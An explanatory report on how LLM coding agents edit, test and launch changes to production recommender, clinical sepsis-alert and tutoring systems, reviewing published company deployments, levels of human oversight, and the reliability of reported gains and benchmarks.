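# Reliability of LLM coding agents that modify production machine-learning and decision systems

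## How a change to a live decision system reaches the people it affects

An LLM coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Large internet companies now use these agents on recommender systems, which pick the videos or posts each user gets. The agents edit the training setup and goals of those systems as well as their program code. A recommender is one kind of production system, which is software whose outputs reach real people, such as users of a website, patients in a hospital or students in a school.

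An edit to a live decision system goes through a series of checks before it affects people. Engineers designed most of these checks for changes made by other engineers. Whether anyone can trust an agent with such a system depends a good deal on what each check can catch and who can stop the change at that point.

### What a coding agent does that older tools do not

A code-completion tool proposes the next few lines in a programmer's open file. The programmer accepts or rejects them, runs the program and works out what went wrong. A coding agent runs the program itself, reads the error messages or training results, and edits the code again.

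An automatic hyperparameter tuner adjusts numbers that engineers would otherwise set by hand. For example, many platforms rank videos by a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i s_i$, where each $s_i$ is a predicted user behaviour (such as a click or a long watch) and each $w_i$ is its weight. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2024), an account of YouTube's ranker written mostly by Google staff, describes such a formula as the usual industry practice. A tuner can only try different weights and keep the best, whereas a coding agent can also add predictions or replace the sum with another formula, because the formula is code. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent that edits YouTube's ranking model in this way. It can rewrite the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training), the network architecture, and the reward definition,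 which sets the model's training objective.

Being able to edit source code does not make an agent a better tuner than classical algorithms. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two on training a small language model with a fixed compute budget. The classical tuners consistently won when both could adjust only a fixed set of numbers. Letting the agent edit the source code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with leading models of early 2026. The paper concluded that language models work best alongside classical tuners. The reason to use an agent is therefore to make changes that a tuner cannot, but nobody has set a safe range for those changes in advance.

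A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the tools, checks, memory and rules around the model. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and a smaller body of practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

### A video ranker, a sepsis alert and a mathematics tutor

The video ranker is the one that Wu and colleagues describe. When a user opens a video on YouTube, earlier stages gather candidates for what to watch next and predict how the user would behave towards each. Those predictions, with facts about the user and the video, are the ranker's inputs. The model is a small neural network with roughly ten thousand parameters. For each video it estimates $p_{clk}$, the probability that the user clicks on reaching it in the list; $p_{abd}$, the probability that the user gives up on the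 list at that point; and $R_{lift}$, how much more future satisfaction to expect if the user clicks than if the user gives up. The decision rule sorts the videos by

$$\frac{p_{clk}}{p_{clk}+p_{abd}} \cdot R_{lift}.$$

The outcome that matters is long-term satisfaction, which the company can only infer from what people do later.

The hospital example is the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, which Epic Systems, a vendor of health-record software, released in 2022. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model's inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes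 the model as a large set of small decision trees that use 66 such features. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The decision rule is to alert the clinician when the score exceeds a threshold that each health system picks. The outcome that matters is whether patients with sepsis get treatment in time. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Epic, that organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model as of August 2025.

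The tutoring example is Apprentice Tutors, an algebra practice system described in *Visualizing Intelligent Tutor Interactions for Responsive Pedagogy* (2024). Its inputs are a student's correct steps, errors and hint requests. Its model, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, estimates the probability that the student has mastered each skill, raising the estimate after correct steps and lowering it after errors and hints. The decision rule picks problems that exercise unmastered skills until the estimate for every skill reaches a mastery threshold. Tutors of this family have often set this threshold at 0.95, according to *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026). The outcome that matters is whether the student can still do the algebra later.

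### One edit, from commit to rollback

Suppose an agent working on the video ranker proposes a few-line edit that adds to the reward each time a user shares a video. The reward is the number the model is trained to increase.

The agent's commit records the exact change in the repository's history, so people can review it and later reverse it. Automated tests then build the program and run small checks with known answers. These would catch a misspelt variable or a crash on an empty list, but they cannot establish whether people share the videos they find satisfying.

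Training fits the model to logs of past behaviour under the new reward, which takes hours for the ranking model that Wang and colleagues describe. Offline evaluation then compares the result with the current version (the baseline) on past data that training did not use. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, an older Google guide, Zinkevich recommends using data from after the training period, so a model trained on data up to 5 January should be tested on data from 6 January on. He adds that many teams check the AUC before moving a model to the live servers. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

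Engineers would normally compare the two models' loss, meaning their average error on the training target. But the sharing edit changed the target, so the two losses measure different things. In such cases, Wang and colleagues use a separate offline metric, such as how closely the model's scores track long watches.

If the results are good enough, the change goes to the live servers behind a feature switch, a setting that turns it on or off without new code. A canary release then turns the change on for a small share of traffic and stops if monitoring shows harm. In the video company Kuaishou's agent system, described in its report *AgentX* (2026), a configuration change must stay at this stage for a minimum period before it can go to everyone.

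A canary mostly finds breakage. The team runs an A/B test to learn whether the change helps. It assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares online metrics such as watch time. It also picks guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount whatever the main metric does. The effects are usually tiny. When YouTube first replaced its weighted formula with a simple form of the learned ranker, Wu and colleagues measured a 0.21% gain in long-term satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%), and YouTube launched the change.

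Launch is the decision to give the change to all users. Monitoring then tracks the system's health and metrics for as long as the change is live. If something goes wrong, rollback returns the system to an earlier version. For the sharing edit, that means restoring the old model as well as the old code, because the new model's weights were trained with the new reward. Rollback cannot change what people have already watched under the new ranker, and their reactions stay in the logs unless someone removes them.

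Hospitals can also run a model in silent mode, in which it computes scores that clinicians never see. The hospitals in the study by Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model this way. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the new model took over the alerts while the old one kept scoring silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

### Why faults in machine-learning systems stay hidden

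A test can check a program that totals invoices against the correct total. Machine-learning systems lose much of that protection. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that quick wins from machine learning commonly lead to a lot of maintenance work later, some of it caused by faults that nobody sees.

A wrong input raises no error. *AgentX* reports that its agent, before it had a tool for looking up field names, could invent a plausible one. The code compiled but would have read meaningless data. In other cases the agent wrote a sound scoring rule but never registered it with the serving system, so the rule had no effect. An A/B test of that change would compare the old system with itself, and the team might well conclude that the idea had failed. Similar faults occurred before coding agents existed. Zinkevich describes a data table in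 Google's app store that had not been updated for six months; refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He also describes a pipeline for ranking fresh posts that dropped old ones on purpose. Engineers copied it for a feed where old posts still mattered, and the copy dropped them too. Neither system crashed, since a model trained on worse data adapts to it and performs slightly worse.

No one can write down the correct order of videos for a given user, so engineers judge a model by whether its score beats the baseline's, and a score can rise even when a change isn't working as intended. The *AgentX* team tested a published design in which a "gate" multiplies signals inside the network, and AUC rose by 0.0003. But the training logs showed that the gate's output stayed near zero because its starting weights were too small, which shut off the signal and kept the gate from learning. The code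 was correct, and the team would have recorded a success if it had not specified beforehand what a working gate should look like in the logs. A one-line fix raised the gain to 0.0022.

Everyone relies on proxy measures until the real outcome is known. Wang and colleagues put that delay at days or weeks for user satisfaction, and a tutor's effect on what students remember could take longer to appear.

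The system's outputs also affect its next training data. The YouTube ranker trains continuously on what users did over the past few days, which depends on what it showed them. Zinkevich describes a hypothetical new app-store ranker that scores each app by its own click history for a given search. In an A/B test, it behaves almost exactly like the old ranker. After launch, no new apps ever appear, because apps without a click history are never shown and so can't acquire one. During the test, the old ranker was presumably supplying the histories. Wu and colleagues address part of this problem by training both the production model and competing models on small shares of traffic, such as 1%, so that each learns from the results of its own choices.

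Retraining the sepsis model can also create a feedback loop. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, which is a standard approach. But the alert is meant to prompt such orders, so a hospital that retrains the model on its own records may be training it partly on the effects of earlier alerts.

### Harm from code that serves no user

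Production-adjacent code does not serve users directly but changes what they get. It includes training configuration, data pipelines, reward definitions, experiment settings and database migrations. A bad edit to this code will seldom take the service down, but the tutor and sepsis alert cases suggest that agents should not be given more freedom to change it for that reason.

A team might replace the tutor's Bayesian model with a neural network and leave the mastery threshold unchanged. On a public log of American middle-school mathematics practice, Meng and colleagues measured a higher offline AUC for a neural model (0.750) than for the Bayesian one (0.567). But 88.9% of student-skill sequences (one student's attempts at one skill) reached the mastery threshold of 0.80 under the Bayesian model, compared with 11.3% under the neural one.

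The two numbers measure different things. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that the student knows the skill, while the neural model predicts whether the next answer will be correct. The Bayesian model links them through a "slip" rate, for students who know the skill and err anyway, and a "guess" rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{know})(1-\text{slip}) + (1-P(\text{know}))\,\text{guess}.$$

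If the slip rate is 0.1, for example, a student who certainly knows the skill answers correctly only 90% of the time, so a cutoff of 0.95 on the predicted probability of a correct answer would keep that student practising indefinitely. There is also no fixed conversion between the two scales. On data from a university database course the gap ran the other way, with 100% of sequences passing under the neural model and 66.7% under the Bayesian one. All these figures come from replaying old logs, and some students who fell short might have passed with more practice than the logs contain. Still, a difference of that size would be easy to notice in a classroom, even though the threshold setting would be unchanged.

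Sepsis alert thresholds also transfer poorly between hospitals. Wong and colleagues needed a cutoff of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to catch 60% of cases, so an agent that copied a configuration file between hospitals could change how many patients get an alert without touching the model. Many hospitals also use a mute setting to spare staff from repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the model's AUC, scored prediction by prediction, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think that early false alarms silence later alerts that would have mattered. Their study is a preprint on one regional hospital group, and no clinician saw the alerts. Wong and colleagues, however, recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. This disagreement is a reason to test a mute setting as carefully as a new model.

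### How much the agent may do alone

An agent's operators choose how far along this path it can go without a person. Four rungs cover most arrangements.

| Rung | What the agent does alone | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Writes an idea or a patch | Apply it, test it and take it through every later stage |
| Opens a change for review | Edits a separate copy of the code and runs the tests | Accept or reject the change |
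| Runs experiments | Starts training jobs, offline evaluations and, where allowed, A/B tests | Make the launch decision |
| Launches by itself | Everything, up to giving the change to all users | Watch, and switch the agent off if necessary |

*AURA* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in recommenders. The agent can read production data but not alter it, and it edits code only in an isolated copy. A named engineer must review and promote any change. With the YouTube agent, engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics, and the agent does the work in between, including running live experiments.

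Other scales describe the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, from operator, who directs every action, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only monitor the agent and switch it off. It places coding agents such as Devin at the approver level, where the agent turns to a person only after a failure or before a risky step, and raises the question of how to keep such approvals meaningful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

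For the systems here, the most important step comes in the middle of the experiment rung, when an agent that trains models on old logs becomes able to start A/B tests. Before then, its mistakes can waste computing time and mislead its operators. Once it can start tests, its mistakes also reach people before anyone has decided to launch a change.

An agent can have different levels of authority for different kinds of action. Jarmak recommends raising its authority one level at a time within a single class of action, so that a good record with optimizer settings doesn't give it more freedom to change reward definitions. She also distinguishes advisory review from a gate that can stop execution. If the launch script runs even when a reviewer rejects the change, the agent already has the highest level of authority.

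## What agents have achieved in live recommender systems

At YouTube and Kuaishou, agents start A/B tests on live users, and both companies say the agents have produced changes good enough to launch. Agents at NetEase, Meta and Disney do much of the same work but hand it to engineers before any change reaches users. The companies' own staff wrote the reports on how well these agents perform.

### YouTube's fast and slow agents

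Long-term satisfaction takes days or weeks to show, so testing every idea directly against it would take far too long. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the problem as two nested searches. Let $\Phi$ stand for everything an engineer might change: the optimizer, the architecture and the reward. For a given $\Phi$, training finds the model weights $\theta^*(\Phi)$ that minimise the training loss. The outer search looks for

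$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} M(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\Phi) \le C,$$

where $M$ stands for the online metrics and $G$ for costs, such as the cost of training, that must stay within a limit $C$. Engineers used to do the outer search by hand. Two agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model now do most of it.

The offline agent is fast and does not affect users. It starts a new run every day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score the candidates. The online agent runs once a day and controls the live traffic. It ranks all the candidates so far and picks a shortlist of the top few. Its prompt includes guardrail metrics. A candidate that enters the shortlist gets a trained model and a share of traffic. It keeps collecting data until it drops off the shortlist, when the agent shuts down its experiment.

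Both agents read the same experiment journal, which records every configuration tried, its offline score and any online results. The offline agent can use it to see which directions looked good on past data but then failed with users.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the journal matters on a narrower task, improving the optimizer. They ran each variant of the agent six times, with 70 ideas per run, and standardised the resulting losses (lower is better). The full system scored −0.84 (interval −1.70 to −0.01), and an agent without history scored 1.05 (0.94 to 1.16). A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did almost as badly even with the full history, scoring 0.85 (0.66 to 1.05). Wang and colleagues also call it critical to tell the model that it is an expert engineer, but the evidence for that is thin. Removing the instruction gave a score of −0.52, with an interval (−1.43 to 0.38) that covers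 most of the full system's.

An agent that reads the whole codebase starts to make things up once its input reaches about 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The team therefore split the work among three personas, each with its own prompt and tools. The optimizer persona changes the training rule, the architecture persona rewrites parts of the network, and both compare candidates by their loss. The reward persona first queries user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and then rewrites the reward accordingly. Each persona edits about ten lines of a model definition of about a thousand lines, which is typical of an engineer's change.

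Two problems led to changes in the prompt. When the agent had to write out a whole configuration, it made syntax errors or left out settings that should have stayed, so it now writes only the lines that change. It also tended to propose small changes, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after one of 0.1, so the prompt now specifies a fixed mix of safe and bold ideas.

### The gains at YouTube

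Wang and colleagues report nine changes, seven of them on the main surface they studied (a surface is a place on the site where recommendations appear). They measured each change on two metrics they do not name, one for all of YouTube and one for the surface itself. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer (RMSprop) | +0.06% (+0.03 to +0.09) | +0.12% (+0.05 to +0.19) |
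| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to +0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to +0.13) |
| Training made 2 times faster again | +0.01% (−0.03 to +0.05) | +0.09% (+0.04 to +0.15) |
| Gated architecture | +0.06% (+0.02 to +0.11) | +0.14% (+0.08 to +0.21) |
| Refined gate | −0.02% (−0.05 to +0.01) | +0.12% (+0.05 to +0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (+0.02 to +0.08) | +0.17% (+0.13 to +0.22) |
| Retuned reward | +0.05% (+0.01 to +0.08) | +0.21% (+0.13 to +0.29) |
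| Second surface: new optimizer (FTRL) | +0.03% (+0.01 to +0.05) | +0.16% (+0.06 to +0.26) |
| Second surface: wide-and-deep network | +0.08% (+0.04 to +0.13) | +1.10% (+0.98 to +1.22) |

On the main surface, four of the seven changes significantly raised the YouTube-level metric and six significantly raised the surface-level one. The two speed changes had no significant effect on the YouTube-level metric, but they were meant to cut training time without hurting users. Together they cut it eightfold, and the second also raised the surface-level metric. The refined gate raised the surface-level metric but not the YouTube-level one, so it may only have moved activity from one part of the site to another.

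Engineers had tried for several months to find reward settings that improved both metrics and had failed. The agent found a solution in two weeks by changing four settings. It had no offline metric to guide it, so the online agent tested every setting it tried in live experiments on real users.

Across all launches on the surface over six months, the agent's improvements beat an average of 64% of the manually developed ones on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric. The agent also runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for the human workflow.

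Language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of an engineer's pay. This excludes the cost of computing power for training. Each model costs the same to train whoever proposed it, so training for ten times as many experiments costs about ten times as much.

### Kuaishou's path from 374 ideas to 10 launches

Kuaishou's system, AgentX, divides the work by stage. A brainstorm agent gathers ideas from past experiments, system documentation, data queries and research papers. It sorts them into ideas that are ready to build, ideas that need a data check first and ideas that must wait for better infrastructure. A human reviewer then approves, revises, defers or rejects the shortlisted ideas. A developing agent writes the code, checks it with automatic tools and puts it behind a feature switch. An evaluation agent assigns the traffic, reads the A/B results and recommends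 keeping, extending or discarding the change. It also records why ideas failed, so that the brainstorm agent can avoid them.

*AgentX* describes three weeks in which three parallel runs of this loop, called "workers", served the company's main feed and its commercial "life-service" business. They produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 went live as experiments and 10 did well enough for full release. Eight of the ten were for the main feed, where they increased the time users spend in the app by a combined 0.561%. The other two were for life services, with a reported value of more than 100 million yuan in annual revenue.

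Few ideas failed at the coding stage, since 94% of the approved ideas became running experiments. Most of the losses came earlier, when 268 ideas failed review, or later, when 90 of the 100 experiments fell short of a launch.

The reasons for the 268 rejections were as follows.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Another experiment already held the setting that the idea would change | 64.7% |
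| The idea needed user or item data that the live system did not have | 14.5% |
| The idea broke a hard rule or went outside the permitted scope | 7.5% |
| A switch that the idea depended on was off | 6.4% |
| The idea repeated an earlier or current experiment | 5.2% |
| The idea was weak or risked harming a guardrail metric | 1.2% |
| The setting or code that the idea needed did not exist | 0.6% |

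*AgentX* counts only rule violations and weak ideas as the agent's mistakes, about 8.7% of the total, and concludes that the real obstacle is operational. The counting method favours that conclusion. Each idea went into the first category that applied. Occupied settings were checked first and weak ideas near the end, so a weak idea that was also blocked counted only as blocked. Repeated ideas also count as operational friction, even though the agent can check a record of past experiments.

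Only about three ideas were rejected in review as weak or risky, yet nine in ten of the experiments that followed produced nothing to launch. Review before the test can evidently establish whether an idea can run, but finding out whether it works requires a test on live users.

About 173 of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment was already using the setting they needed. This also casts doubt on the report's claim that output would rise almost in line with the number of workers, which assumes that ideas don't compete for a shared resource. More workers would presumably cause more of these conflicts. The report's proposal to check which settings are free before brainstorming begins would stop the agent wasting effort on blocked ideas, but it would not create more settings to test.

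### One AgentX change in detail

One of the launch candidates resembles the sharing edit from the previous section. The agent's goal was to raise watch time without reducing the number of videos shown. It proposed giving more weight to what people do after watching, such as sharing, saving or replaying a video. Its first formula was

$$S_1 = B_r\,(1 + \beta P),$$

where $B_r$ is the existing relevance score, $P$ measures these after-watching behaviours and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. In the A/B test, user watch time rose by 0.021%, which was too little to be reliable, and the number of active devices moved down by 0.023%. *AgentX* suggests that the formula also promoted low-quality viral videos and bait, which people share too.

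The agent then proposed a second version:

$$S_2 = B_d\,\bigl(1 + \beta(u)\,\max(P - \tau,\, 0)\bigr).$$

Here a video gets a boost only if $P$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and the weight $\beta(u)$ depends on how active the user is. Watch time rose by 0.071%, the number of videos shown rose by 0.118%, and the user-experience guardrail metrics held steady.

This is a good example of an agent using a failed test to design a better one, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation because the second version also replaced the relevance score $B_r$ with $B_d$, a score aimed at watch time, which the test measured. The gain might have come largely from that swap, and separating the effects of the three changes would have taken more tests. AgentX still saved the lesson that the boost becomes more reliable with all three changes in place, and the brainstorm agent can use it for future ideas.

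### What an agent's launch is worth

*AgentX* compares one of its workers with one engineer working in the traditional way.

| Per worker per week | AgentX | Engineer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Results fit for launch | 1.1 | 0.08 | 13.8 |
| Gain in app time | 0.0623% | 0.0167% | 3.7 |
| Share of ideas that reach launch | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.53 |

The agent produces about 14 times as many launches but only 3.7 times the gain, so each launch must be worth less. Dividing gain by launches gives about 0.057% for the agent and 0.21% for the engineer, a ratio of 0.27. The table also implies how many ideas each side tried. The agent got through about 42 a week, whereas the engineer's 0.08 launches at a success rate of 5.1% imply about 1.6. The overall advantage is therefore

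$$\underbrace{26}_{\text{ideas}} \times \underbrace{0.53}_{\text{launch rate}} \times \underbrace{0.27}_{\text{gain per launch}} \approx 3.7.$$

The agent tries 26 times as many ideas, each idea is about half as likely to reach launch, and each launch adds roughly a quarter as much app time as an engineer's. The last figure slightly understates the agent's gain per launch, because two of the ten launches were for life services and added revenue rather than app time. Dividing the 0.561% gain among the eight main-feed launches gives 0.070% each, about a third of the gain from an engineer's launch.

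The difference matters because each launch takes reviewers' time and adds code and settings that someone must maintain, and this work doesn't shrink with the launch's benefit. A team that adopts such an agent might take on 14 times as many changes for less than four times the benefit, the kind of trade-off Sculley and colleagues warned about.

Some of the ten launches may also be false positives. If none of the 100 tested changes had any effect, two or three would still show a significant gain by chance at the usual 5% level. AgentX also requires a minimum effect size and checks other metrics, which should remove some of these. But picking the best results from many noisy tests still tends to overstate the gains.

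Concurrent experiments rose from 15 to 60 over the three weeks, and weekly launches from two to five. The report attributes this to AgentX improving itself. One part of the system rewrites the instructions of a single agent at a time and keeps the new version only if it scores better on replayed tasks. Three weekly figures from a new deployment are too little data to separate the effect of this self-improvement from that of the ordinary fixes any new system needs.

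### Agents that stop before live users

NetEase uses an agent called AutoLR on the feeds of DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that researches ideas, edits the code, trains the models and packages the best candidates. Engineers decide which packages enter an A/B test, and a launch review determines which go to all users.

AutoLR first asks several specialised agents for proposals based on the same briefing, without showing them each other's answers. Other agents then look for unsupported assumptions and practical problems. An ordinary program with fixed rules decides which proposals are eligible and runs one at a time. Among other things, it scores each direction by its estimated success rate,

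$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{attempts} + 2},$$

so that one success in one attempt counts as 2/3 rather than as certainty.

Over several months, AutoLR completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and nine launch reviews recorded gains with live users. In eight of the nine, time spent on content rose by between 1.01% and 1.73%. Each of these gains is more than ten times AgentX's average, which may mean that DASHEN had more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gains. They add up the nine results to a 10.83% gain in time spent but warn readers not to treat the sum as a measured effect. NetEase's surviving records don't link the launches to particular offline trials, so nobody can work out how many trials a launch takes.

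Meta ranks ads with dozens of separate models, and a technique that works for one may never reach the others, because trying it on another model takes a senior engineer days or weeks. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs these trials in a separate copy of the code. The agent stores what it learns about each technique in shared text files for later sessions on other models. After each stage, an engineer can approve the work, ask for changes or end the session.

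All of A-MLE's measured gains come from offline tests on past data. On one small experimental model, the agent reduced prediction error by 0.44% in its simplest set-up and by 2.56% when it could draw on several sources of ideas. It did best when it applied a technique proven on one model to a similar one, and it struggled when a model's baseline had recently changed. A-MLE had "multiple times" the productivity of engineers and a "much higher" acceptance rate for its proposals, but the paper gives no figures for either, and acceptance depended on offline results.

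Gao and colleagues conclude that an agent's reliability depends more on its harness than on the reasoning ability of its model. In a test of basic operations, an agent with Meta-specific knowledge scored 68%, one with general machine-learning tools scored 16%, and a language model on its own scored 8%. But when they kept the harness fixed and changed the model, the weaker models could not run the workflow at all. The poor result for the smaller Gemini model at YouTube also suggests that a good harness cannot make up for a weak model. NetEase moved its routine work from Claude Opus-class models to cheaper DeepSeek ones and now pays 3 to 4 yuan per trial in model fees. But it changed the harness and other things during the same period, so the move does not show whether the harness or the model matters more.

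In Disney's AURA, a language model reads viewing sessions from two streaming platforms and flags those where the recommendations served the user badly. Other agents group these sessions by type of failure, look for a likely cause in the recommender's code and open a change for an engineer to review. In one run on each platform, AURA examined 96,801 and 101,594 sessions at a total cost of about $600. The most common failure on both platforms was recommending the wrong genre.

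Disney's team tested two of AURA's proposed fixes for the genre problem on past data, without exposing users to them. Neither improved the ranking for the 1,911 affected sessions, and the overall metrics stayed within 0.1% of the baseline. An agent can therefore describe a fault convincingly and offer a sensible fix, but still be wrong about the fault, the fix or both.

Google's AgenticRecTune seems to do narrower work. *AgentX* describes it as tuning configurations across the stages of a recommender and drawing lessons directly from A/B results. The Kuaishou team thinks this is risky because a good result doesn't show why a change worked, and a lesson without an explanation may fail elsewhere, as the team's own formula for after-watching behaviour shows.

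### Where each system stands on the scale of autonomy

None of the systems in the table below launches changes by itself. Three of them differ mainly in what a person sees before a change affects any users.

| System | Rung reached | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| AURA | Opens a change for review | Whether to accept each change, and everything after that |
| A-MLE | Runs experiments, on past data only | Whether to continue after each stage |
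| AutoLR | Runs experiments, on past data only | Which changes enter an A/B test, and which launch |
| AgentX | Runs experiments, including A/B tests | Which ideas to build, and which results launch |
| YouTube's agents | Runs experiments, including A/B tests | The initial research idea, and what to do with the results |

At NetEase, an engineer chooses among finished changes that already have offline results. At Kuaishou, a reviewer approves an idea before the code exists. YouTube's agents have the most freedom of the five, because an engineer may supply only the general research idea and the agent then chooses which changes to test on users.

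### How far to trust the results

Most of the reported gains come from A/B tests, which are strong evidence that a particular change had an effect. They are much weaker evidence about the agent that proposed the change, because judging the agent requires knowing what else it tried. Wang and colleagues list nine changes from a system that runs about 100 experiments a week, but don't say how many live tests failed. All nine of NetEase's launch reviews were positive. Companies also have little reason to publish accounts of agents that achieved nothing, so the published systems are probably better than average. The Kuaishou and Disney reports are more informative because the first gives a full count of ideas and the second includes failed fixes.

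Nobody assigned tasks at random to agents or engineers, so the comparisons between them may be biased in either direction. At YouTube, the old optimizer settings had stayed the same because tuning them took too much effort, so the agent may have found easy gains. Engineers may also launch changes to meet a legal requirement or save money, and such changes would look poor on an engagement metric. The comparisons could instead understate what agents can do if engineers had already found the best ideas. Kuaishou's comparison is the least certain, since *AgentX* doesn't explain how it measured the engineer's output, and the comparison leaves out the time people spend reviewing the agent's work.

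Kuaishou's 0.561% gain is the sum of results from different tests. This sum may overstate the combined gain, because two changes that each help alone can help less together. It would be more reliable to keep a small group of users on the old system and compare them with everyone else after a few months.

Most of these metrics measure how much people use or spend rather than whether they benefit. Kuaishou measures app time and revenue, and NetEase measures time spent and content viewed. YouTube's stated goal is long-term satisfaction, but the new reward its agent wrote gives weight to a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content. In one of Kuaishou's life-service tests, a second AI model read users' profiles and histories to infer which ads they might respond to, such as car ads for a professional driver who had searched for vehicle prices. AgentX turned the model's suggestions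 into a live change that raised revenue by 4.7% in a large group of users, but the report includes no measure of whether those users were better off.

### The arguments for wider use and for caution

The builders of these systems argue for wider use. Wang and colleagues argue that engineers lack the time to explore most possible changes to a mature system, and that agents remove this limit. *AgentX* predicts that progress will depend mainly on computing power instead of the number of engineers. Gao and colleagues argue more modestly that agents are especially useful for the many models that experts rarely have time to improve.

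The best evidence for agents in live recommender systems comes from tasks where engineers know what they want and can easily check the result. YouTube's agent replaced an optimizer that nobody had found time to tune and made training eight times faster, while A-MLE did best at spreading techniques that already worked. The evidence that agents produce better ideas than engineers is weak, and Kuaishou's own figures suggest the opposite.

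Zhang and colleagues, who build these agents, also argue for caution. They warn of a "KEEP ratchet", in which an agent accepts a change because of a lucky score and then uses it as the baseline for later trials, so the error becomes part of the system. AutoLR could accept such a change after a single run because the setting that would have adjusted for noise was off. Zhang and colleagues want agents to search widely but make lasting changes only when fixed rules confirm the evidence.

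Disney's team worries about harm that is hard to see in averages. On the family platform, *AURA* found 533 sessions with recommendations unsuited to the user's age, which were only 2.8% of the sessions it had marked as bad. An agent that maximises average watch time could make this problem worse without a visible drop in its score.

Failed tests can also harm users. At Kuaishou, 90 of the 100 experiments gave some users a version that the company then chose not to launch. The harm to each person was probably tiny, and engineers' experiments fail too. But an agent that runs eight times as many experiments at once exposes more people to changes that don't work, or exposes the same people more often, and none of these companies counts that exposure as a harm.

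## Testing the agent before it is given real work

YouTube and Kuaishou each adapted their agents to their own systems. Another team can't assume the same model will do as well with different code and tools, so it needs to test the agent on the kind of work it plans to hand over.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model picks its output partly at random, so an agent that solves a task today may fail the same task tomorrow. Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

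$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (pass@3) and a 72.9% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). Jarmak advises teams to choose the measure whose failures most resemble failures in deployment. Pass@k suits a search for a better optimizer on past data, where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt and failed ones waste only computing time. For a database migration or the setup of an A/B test, pass^k is more suitable because every attempt takes effect.

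The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. A harness that detects a failed step and retries it once raises that figure to about 98%. The figure stays at 60% if the failures raise no error, because the harness can't tell which steps to retry.

An average success rate of 90% can also describe two different agents. One succeeds nine times in ten on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and never on the tenth. For the second agent, pass@3 and pass^3 are both 90%, and retries don't help. Distinguishing the two agents requires running each task repeatedly.

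An agent can also finish a run without succeeding. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

### An open test on recommender tasks

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six recommender tasks outside any company's systems. Each task starts from a working copy of a published model. Three of the models generate recommendations from a user's history and three predict clicks. The agent has twelve hours and one GPU to improve the model, and it cannot use the internet or see the correct answers for the test data. The study paired three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) with three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Terminus-2). Seven of the pairings were compatible, and each ran three times per task.

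The agents beat the baseline in 35 of the 42 combinations of task and pairing, with a mean relative gain of 16.1%. Most of that gain came from one task, TIGER, where the average was 63%; the other five tasks averaged about 7%. Gains were also much larger on generative tasks (29.2%) than on click prediction (3.1%), where one baseline already had an AUC of 0.9645 and little room to improve. On IntSR, a model that handles both search and recommendation, five of the seven pairings made the results worse. Tian and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled to improve one function without harming the other.

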